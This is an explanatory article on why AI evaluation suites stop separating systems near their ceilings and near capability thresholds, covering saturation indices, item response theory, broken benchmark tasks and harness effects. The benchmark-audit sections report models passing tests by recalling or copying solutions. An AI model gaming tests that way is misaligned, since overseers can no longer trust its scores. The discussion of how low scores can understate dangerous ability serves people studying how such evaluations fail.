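# Evaluation suites that stop discriminating near a capability threshold

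## What it means for a test to discriminate

Developers, governments and outside researchers measure what AI systems can do with evaluation suites, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Each task or question is called an item, and the usual score is the share of items a system gets right. Suppose one system scores 97% on a suite of 1,000 items and another scores 98%. Is the second system more capable?

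Nobody can tell from those two scores alone whether the second system is better. It got ten more items right, but the 1,000 items are only a sample of the tasks that the suite stands for, and another 1,000 of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) for a score *s* on *n* items. It comes to about half a point for each system and 0.7 points for the gap between them. By a common convention, a gap counts as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 1.4 points here, and the actual gap is one point. The suite would need roughly 1,900 items for a one-point gap between scores this high to meet that standard. An evaluator who has each system's results on the individual items, which a reader with only the two percentages lacks, can sometimes draw a firmer conclusion. If the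 second system solved everything that the first one solved and ten items more, chance is a poor explanation.

The last few items may also be faulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified, a suite of software-repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks systems often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected how much of the material a system had seen in training. The extra point on such a suite could come from familiarity rather than skill.

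A test's discrimination is its power to tell systems of different ability apart. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures it by the standard deviation of scores among systems released at about the same time. As that spread shrinks towards zero, the scores stop carrying any information about which system is better.

### Ceiling, floor and informative range

How well a test discriminates between two systems depends on how hard its items are for those systems. An item that both systems always solve, or that neither can solve, adds the same amount to each score, so only items between these extremes can show a difference between the systems.

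A test's ceiling and floor are the highest and lowest scores that systems can get on it. These are nominally 100% and 0%, but random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, and faulty items can hold the ceiling below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted growth curves to the best scores on 14 benchmarks (widely shared suites) from 2019 to 2025. The curve for MMLU, a broad academic exam, levelled off at 94%, and the curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 92%. These fits need some care, because the best-fitting curve for HumanEval, a programming test, levelled off at 104%, which is impossible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* concludes from this that HumanEval had not yet saturated, whereas Akhtar and colleagues use it as their example of a benchmark that had. The two conclusions rest on different measures, since the best score can still be rising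 when the top systems' scores are close together.

A test's informative range is the band of ability, between its floor and ceiling, where a change in ability noticeably changes the score. A plot of score against ability is typically S-shaped, nearly flat near the floor and ceiling and steep in between. If all the items are about equally hard, the steep part covers a narrow range of ability, and the test separates systems sharply within it. Mixing item difficulties widens the range, but fewer items then help separate systems at any one level.

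A suite's items fix the range of ability it can measure, and that range stays the same as systems improve. During a capability transition, a period in which systems go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at a kind of task, the best systems can cross the whole range. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a suite of biology research tasks published in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part that asks for corrections to laboratory instructions, where human experts with internet access scored about 79%. The two months are counted from the test's publication, not from the start of the transition, so they show how briefly the new test stayed hard but not how long the ability took to develop.

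### Three uses of one test

Evaluators use suites to rank systems available at the same time, to track progress from year to year, and to decide whether a system is below a dangerous level of ability. The same score can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an illustrative danger test made up of questions about developing biological weapons, with accuracy above 50% as the warning sign. If the questions were open-ended, so that guessing earned no marks, and two systems scored 3% and 4%, the scores would be useless for ranking the systems. They would still be the safety result the developer hoped for, because both are far below 50%.

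A year later, two newer systems score 55% and 70%. The test ranks them easily and shows clear progress over time. But it no longer works as a safety check, because neither system scores below the mark. The scores don't show that either system is dangerous, since a system might answer most of the questions and still be no help to someone working with real materials in a real laboratory.

When the scores reach 97% and 98%, the ranking fails again. The test remains useful longest for tracking progress, because the rise from 70% to 98% is clear even if the last point is not, but it can't show any further gains. Its scores were distorting progress even before that, because the same increase in ability adds fewer points near the ceiling, which makes steady progress look like a slowdown.

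Ranking can fail anywhere on the scale if the systems being compared are close together. Tracking fails at the two ends. A check that a system is below a danger level fails once scores rise above the range low enough to be reassuring. This can happen in the middle of the scale, so a developer who watches only for scores near 100% will notice too late.

### Capability thresholds and the argument from inability

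The danger level matters because developers have tied decisions to it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI's policy has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company commits not to deploy a system that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development as well.

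Most of these thresholds are described in words rather than defined by scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places one at systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. No one can run that as an experiment, so someone has to choose tests that stand in for it. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a system has passed a threshold. METR notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers.

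The usual way to connect a test result to a capability threshold is the argument from inability, that the system is safe to release because it cannot do the task. Clymer and colleagues compare it to explaining that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. They describe what the argument must establish as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where people will use it.

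A red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, first lists the ways in which a user, or the system itself, could cause a disaster if nothing restrained them. It then designs harmless proxy tasks such that a system that fails the proxy could not carry out the real plan. For example, setting up an account on an online labour market without help might be the proxy for surviving on the internet and earning money. The developer shows that the system fails the proxies even after extra training on human demonstrations. The argument also assumes that this training would have brought the ability out if it were there, that the system will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. The test score supports only the claim that the system fails the proxies, and the rest of the argument depends on judgement.

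Developers have relied heavily on inability arguments. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes them as the core of safety cases up to that point, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also used one in its sketch of a safety case for a current system. The reasoning was often implicit. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the companies were in effect relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety.

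A test that serves this argument is a rule-out evaluation, one chosen so that a low score is evidence that a system is below a capability threshold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think this evidence is weak, because a system that completes a task can certainly do it, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. They cite a test of finding and exploiting software flaws in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, one class of flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a better harness, the software around a model during a test, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. They conclude that tests can set a lower bound on ability but not an upper one.

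That objection is serious, though it applies less to some cases than to others. Few people would worry that a better harness could turn GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, into a weapons expert, an example Clymer and colleagues use. They propose a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the system fails both the dangerous task and much easier versions of it, so that a better harness would still leave it short. A low score alone does not show this margin, because if every item is about as hard as the dangerous task, a system just below the threshold and one far below it will both score near zero. A useful rule-out evaluation needs items easy enough that scores start to rise well before the threshold, while there is still time to act.

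Even then the warning may come late, for two reasons that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Systems may gain the dangerous ability so soon after the easier ones that no evaluation happens in between, or a single improvement may produce both at once. Google DeepMind has since added a lower tier to its own policy. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching this tier triggers an assessment before a system gets to the critical level. The extra tier helps if systems approach that level gradually, but does little if they pass both tiers between two tests.

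Clymer and colleagues rated the argument from inability as practical and able to give strong confidence, but they did not expect it to hold for more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities as well. Developers' own statements now reflect this change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity for its model Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

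### Saturation and stagnation

A test can stop discriminating in two ways, which need different remedies, though people in the field commonly call the test saturated in either case. Akhtar and colleagues reserve "saturation" for the case in which the best systems score close to the ceiling and can't be separated statistically. If the best systems are just as hard to separate but score well below the ceiling, the test has stagnated.

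If five leading systems all scored between 97% and 98% on a 1,000-item suite, the suite would be saturated. Scores between 41% and 43% would instead indicate stagnation, because noise is larger near the middle of the scale and a two-point difference is well within it. The systems may share a limitation, the scoring may be noisy, or many of the items may be broken. Stagnation can end without any change to the test when a new kind of system can do what the others could not. A saturated test needs harder items to discriminate again, however much the systems improve.

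Telling the two apart in practice is difficult because evaluators seldom have good estimates of a test's noise or its true ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks with an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth systems with the statistical error, and found 29 highly or very highly saturated. The index doesn't account for how high the scores are, so the 29 may include tests that have only stagnated. The count also depends on the researchers' decision to use the square root of the number of items as the sample size, which keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the square root, five systems spread from 97% to 98% on 1,000 items get an index of 0.94, which is "very high"; with the full item count, they get 0.13, which is "low". When the researchers switched between the two rules, only about 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same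 category, although most moves were to a neighbouring category. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated is more reliable than the count, since it hardly changed.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling can also reflect progress, if the test is sound and systems really have mastered the task. In a rule-out evaluation, however, mastery is the worst outcome, because the developer was relying on failure at the task as evidence of safety. Scores that stay low can leave that evidence intact, even though they make systems hard to rank.

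Failing to rule out a risk does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not resolve the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic still had to choose its safeguards, even though its tests did not discriminate at the capability level where it had to make that decision.

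## Why a test tells less as scores near its ceiling

Item response theory, a statistical model that psychologists developed for scoring exams, makes it possible to calculate how much a test loses near its ceiling. In this model the chance of solving an item depends on how far a system's ability exceeds the item's difficulty, with both on one scale. For a system of ability θ and an item of difficulty *b*, the chance of success is

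*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so the chance is 73% for a system one unit above the difficulty and 95% for a system three units above it.

### From noise in the score to error in ability

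An evaluator estimates a system's ability from its score by reading the curve backwards. Suppose a suite has 100 items, all with difficulty *b* and *a* = 1. A system of ability *b* should score about 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The curve at that level rises 25 points per unit of ability, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 5/25, or 0.20 units.

A system five units more able should score 99.3%, with a standard error of only 0.8 points, so its score is more precise than the weaker system's. But the curve is so flat here that a unit of ability adds only about 0.66 points, and the standard error therefore corresponds to 1.23 units of ability.

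The slope of the curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), and the noise in the score is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*) for *n* items. Both shrink towards zero as *P* approaches 1, but the slope shrinks faster because the noise contains only the square root of *P*(1 − *P*). Dividing the noise by the slope gives the standard error of ability, 1/√(*n* × *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)), where *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) is the information from each item. If the items are independent, their information adds up, so the standard error of ability on any suite is 1/√(total information).

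| Ability | Expected score | Standard error of score | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 50% | 5.0 points | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| *b* + 1 | 73% | 4.4 points | 19.7 | 0.23 |
| *b* + 2 | 88% | 3.2 points | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| *b* + 3 | 95% | 2.1 points | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| *b* + 4 | 98% | 1.3 points | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| *b* + 5 | 99% | 0.8 points | 0.66 | 1.23 |

This suite still measures a system that scores 88% fairly well, and most of the loss in precision comes above 95%. Two systems of similar ability near *b* must differ by about 0.55 units for the suite to separate them by the usual 1.96 standard errors, which means one has 1.7 times the other's odds of solving an item. Near *b* + 5, they must differ by about 3.4 units, or 30 times the odds.

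Even the figure of 1.23 is optimistic, because the formula is a poor approximation when a system makes very few mistakes. A system at *b* + 5 has about an even chance of getting all 100 items right. A perfect score gives no best estimate of ability, because a higher ability would always make that score slightly more likely. A system below *b* + 3.5 would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so a system that gets one is probably above that level, but the evaluator can't tell how far above.

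Adding items of the same difficulty can bring the error back down to 0.20, but the test would need about 550 items for a system at *b* + 3 and about 3,800 for one at *b* + 5. For the stronger system, 100 items of difficulty *b* + 5 would be enough. A designer who doesn't know how able the next systems will be can spread the difficulties instead. With 20 items at each of five levels from *b* − 4 to *b* + 4, the error rises from 0.20 to 0.32 for a system at *b* but falls from 1.23 to 0.45 for one at *b* + 5.

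Raising an item's steepness, *a*, from 1 to 2 quadruples its information for systems whose ability matches its difficulty, but cuts it to about a fifth for systems three units above. A suite of steep items placed at a capability threshold would therefore measure systems very precisely at the threshold and very poorly far above or below it.

### An index of saturation

Estimating item difficulties requires results on individual items, but leaderboards often publish only overall scores. The index that Akhtar and colleagues used to classify benchmarks needs only the top scores and the number of items. Suppose the best system on a 1,000-item suite scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%.

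The calculation first replaces the number of items with an effective sample size, *n*^0.5, which is 31.6 for this suite. It then finds the standard error of the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅:

√((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^0.5)

This comes to 6.2 points. Dividing the actual gap of 3 points by 6.2 gives the normalised range, *R* = 0.48. The index is exp(−*R*²), which is 0.79 here. It equals 1 when the best and fifth-best scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" above 0.9, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, and "very low" below 0.01.

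With the true sample size of 1,000, the standard error of the gap is 1.1 points, *R* is 2.7 and the index is 0.0006. The suite's saturation, measured on the same five systems, drops from high to very low, and the gap would now be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

Switching between the two sample sizes moved most of the 60 benchmarks to another category but kept them in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the best system with the third-best instead of the fifth-best, the correlation was also 0.92, and about half of the benchmarks changed category.

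The square root is hard to defend as a measure of sampling error, but the full count is also a problem, because comparing the best and worst of five scores exaggerates the differences between them. If five systems were equally able and their errors were independent, the best and fifth scores would still differ by about 1.6 ordinary standard errors on average. With the full count, the index would then typically be about 0.07, which is "low" saturation. The square root avoids this by enlarging the standard error, but it enlarges it more for bigger suites. A gap counts as high saturation if it is below about 1.9 ordinary standard errors on 100 items, but on 10,000 items the limit rises to nearly 6.

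The worked examples from Akhtar and colleagues show how the index behaves. The scores come from leaderboards led by models that were recent in 2025, so they illustrate the method rather than the current state of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Gap, best to fifth | *R* | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | regularly updated mixed questions | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | very high |
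| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.30 | 0.92 | very high |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 | high |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite false answers | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level academic questions | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22 | low |

Akhtar and colleagues treat systems as statistically similar when their scores differ by no more than 1.96 enlarged standard errors. The labels don't fit well with this rule, because all five benchmarks meet it, even Humanity's Last Exam, where the best system leads the fifth by more than 11 points. So the number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on where the labels begin as well as on the sample size.

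Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so their index ignores how high the scores are. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500, even though its leading systems scored only about 79% and those on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

Other things being equal, the index is higher in the middle of the scale, where noise is greatest. Scores of 50% and 47% on 1,000 items give an index of 0.94, compared with 0.79 for 95% and 92%. That is reasonable for a measure of how crowded the leaders are. Item response theory also treats the gap near the ceiling as larger: if all the items are alike with *a* = 1, the gap between 92% and 95% represents about four times as much ability as the gap between 47% and 50%. But an evaluator can't judge whether a suite needs harder items from the index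 without also looking at the scores.

### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues started from 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by AI developers, kept widely used text-only ones with current leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Of the 29 they classed as saturated, 14 were in the "very high" category. They then checked which properties were associated with a high index.

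Larger test sets were less saturated, and this was among the most consistent results when all the properties were considered together. The result comes partly from the formula, because for any given gap between the leading models, more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower saturation index. The finding is still useful to designers, since more items make smaller differences visible, but it is weaker evidence about how benchmarks age than it first appears.

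Age had a modest effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend in the average index was not statistically significant on its own, but age was a more consistent predictor in the joint analysis. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their systems to any test that stays the same, though they say their data can't establish the cause.

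Many designers keep test data private so that systems can't see the answers during training. The study found no reliable benefit from this, but only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private, so it could easily have missed a real one. Even when privacy keeps systems from memorising the answers, a test will stop discriminating once they become able enough to reach its ceiling.

The comparison of answer formats is better balanced, with 28 benchmarks that use multiple-choice or similar questions and 31 that ask for open-ended answers. The two groups don't differ significantly in age, and Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between them. Open-ended questions lower the floor by removing lucky guesses, but that doesn't help distinguish systems near the ceiling.

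Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer. They were less saturated than others of comparable age, but age varied widely between benchmark types, and those written by crowdworkers were older on average. Experts may also write harder items, in which case difficulty would explain the result. Akhtar and colleagues treat the benefit as possible rather than established.

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or test material that had leaked into training data. These 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older (51.5 months on average, compared with 30.9), so people had had more time to find their faults.

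### Faulty items and false ceilings

Faulty items can change what a score means even if no one has noticed the faults. Suppose that 10 of the 100 items in the earlier example are impossible to pass, so the real ceiling is 90%. A system at *b* + 3 scores about 86% and a system at *b* + 5 about 89%. An evaluator who believes that the ceiling is 100% would read these scores as abilities of *b* + 1.8 and *b* + 2.1, so two units of real improvement would look like a third of a unit. The usual formula would also give a standard error of only about 0.3 for each estimate. The evaluator could therefore conclude that the suite still measures ability well and can register further improvement, even though both systems are already close to the real ceiling.

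As systems improve, faulty items also account for a larger share of their failures. If 5% of a suite's items are impossible, those items account for about a tenth of the failures of a system that solves half of the solvable items. Their share rises to about half for a system that solves 95% of the solvable items, and to more than four-fifths for one that solves 99%. The items that the best systems still fail are therefore the ones that most need checking.

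OpenAI checked such items on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Each task gives a system a description of a real problem and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the system's changes. Engineers had reviewed the tasks before the suite's release in 2024 to remove unfair ones. Progress on the suite had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the systems or the tasks were responsible.

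The auditors had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. In one case, the tests called a new function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for changes that the description had not asked for.

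The figure of 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole suite. If no system could pass any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. That would explain most of the slowdown in scores even if ability were improving as fast as before.

But systems could pass some of the faulty tasks from memory, which makes the scores still harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a specific parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for what they remembered of each task. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for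 at least some tasks. One model did so after seeing only a task's identification number.

Faulty items lower a system's score, while remembered answers raise it and can even let the system pass the faulty items. The suite might then still separate the leading systems, and even get a low saturation index, when their scores differ mostly because of what they saw in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro.

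OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 of them, or 27.4% of the suite, were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the suite. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

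The best score on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, so its ceiling must be higher than about 70%. The leading system passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so it must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the suite, or about 69 tasks. Even if the system passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 broken tasks whose main fault was something else.

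A system may pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement or because it already knows the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the suite because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Counting only the impossible tasks, rather than all the broken ones, gives a ceiling closer to the scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reviews the whole suite and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%. The best score is within that range, so the suite may have had very little room left for higher scores.

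The two audits also differ in which faults they could find. The audit of SWE-bench Verified began with tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, and left out the tasks it solved. This made the audit good at finding faults that lower scores but poor at finding tests that accept wrong answers, because those would mostly be among the tasks o3 solved.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, had an even larger share of faults, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. A program checks the answers automatically, so a correct solution may get no marks if the problem or its stored answer is wrong. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count after human review was higher, and the new version released that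 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Before the correction, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers was much closer to the ceiling than it looked. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in those tiers whose solutions were available to OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had withheld. Its overall score was about half, where a sound test of equally hard items is most informative. But 128 of the 300 problems later needed correction or removal. If a model could not score on any of the 128, the highest possible score was 57%. The real limit was probably somewhat higher, since models may still have been able to score on some of them.

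Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the release, reports that correcting the faulty problems raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly the same, as one would expect if the faults had held every system back about equally. The faults would therefore have mattered little to someone who used FrontierMath only to choose the best model. For a safety decision, the level of the score matters more than the ranking, and faults that reject correct answers make a system look less capable than it is. That error is dangerous in a rule-out evaluation, because a developer could take a low score as evidence of safety when the system had actually solved the problems.

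## How fast a capability can pass through a test's range

Even a suite with sound items has a limited life, because its informative range stays fixed while systems improve. Item response theory gives an estimate of how long a suite will last. If all the items are equally hard, a system scores 10% when its ability is 2.2/*a* units below their difficulty and 90% when it is 2.2/*a* units above. The distance between those two points is

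2 ln 9 / *a* = 4.39/*a*

units of ability. If the best systems gain *g* units a year, they cross this distance in 4.39/(*a* × *g*) years. With *a* = 1, the crossing takes 2.2 years at a gain of two units a year and just under nine months at six.

The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so a suite of 10,000 equally hard items goes out of date as fast as a suite of 100. Doubling *a*, which makes the items steeper, halves the crossing. Spreading out the difficulties lengthens it. The suite with 20 items at each of five levels from *b* − 4 to *b* + 4 takes about 8.8 units to go from 10% to 90%, twice as many as a suite with all its items at *b*, but it measures less precisely in the middle.

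Evaluators can miss a crossing if they test too rarely. Suppose the crossing takes four months and they test the best available system every six. If the crossing starts at a random point in their schedule, there is a one-in-three chance that one reading falls below 10% and the next above 90%. Testing every new system as it comes out helps, but ability rises in steps, so a single release that adds more than 4.39/*a* units can skip the whole range.

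### Tasks graded by human time

Some suites rate their tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR combined three sets of tasks, from one-second steps to problems that take an expert eight hours, to measure systems that no single benchmark could cover. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, about five minutes for GPT-4 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

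If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, each doubling of the longest task keeps the suite useful for another *D* months. Extending a suite's longest tasks from 8 hours to 64 hours adds three doublings. This keeps the suite useful for about 11 more months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a pace within the range of recent estimates for METR's tasks, or 21 more months if it doubles every seven.

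Covering the next 11 months would require tasks of 512 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. Each further 11 months needs tasks eight times as long, so designers who want to time people on every task soon run out of budget and patience.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games, in March 2026. A system sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level in a trial of about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% means the system completed every level in no more actions than that median.

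The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished was about 0.5% when the benchmark was released, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record of 1.5% at the start of June. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through before it acts, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

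An evaluator who checked the score only at the release, at the start of June and in early September would have seen 0.5%, 1.5% and 62.7%. If these were success rates on equally hard items, the odds of success would have risen more than 300-fold in just over five months. By comparison, going from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold rise. The comparison is loose because the score averages efficiency over levels and doesn't simply count successes.

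All of these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same plain interface. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features OpenAI built for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
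|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, scores across the six settings span 45 points, although the model oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, they span only about three points. Astra is therefore at the test's ceiling with the adapter but well below it on the standard harness.

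The difference comes from what the model can retain between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of deleting them, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

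Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games. ARC Prize has not verified that result. The score is also somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score. Anyone designing a harness could also study the public games in advance. Even so, the same model scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games under three different harnesses.

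ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that provider-specific settings make comparisons unfair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason when the purpose is to rank models, and people easily lose track of which harness produced a score. For example, a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

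The higher figure matters more for a rule-out evaluation, because people who misuse a model won't restrict themselves to a plain harness. A developer who relied on Sol's 13% would have mistaken the limits of the interface for limits of the model, the same error Barnett and Thiergart warned of with GPT-4 Turbo. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

The latest results date from 4 December and come from a secondhand news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. With provider adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. The standard version therefore still separates the leading models nine months after the release, while the version with adapters leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. ARC Prize plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027.

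### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, took longer to saturate. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its research-level problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the one problem no AI system had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

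If the problems were equally hard and progress was steady, scores would have taken about nine of those fourteen months to rise from 10% to 90%. But Epoch AI corrected the tier's faulty problems between the two scores, so some of the apparent gain may come from those corrections.

Two scores on the original set fall partway through the test's range. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. Only four problems were solved in both runs, which shows how much chance affects a score on so few problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

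OpenAI has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI. This is evidence against familiarity with the problems as the explanation for the rise, though it doesn't settle the question for Astra, a later model.

A newer set of problems is still too hard to distinguish between most of the systems tested. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To pass one, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture on a budget of $300, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra, which is at the ceiling of another mathematics test, scored 3%, and the four other systems scored 0%. A score of zero on 68 problems is compatible with a true success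 rate of up to about 4%, so the results give very little evidence about which of the four is best.

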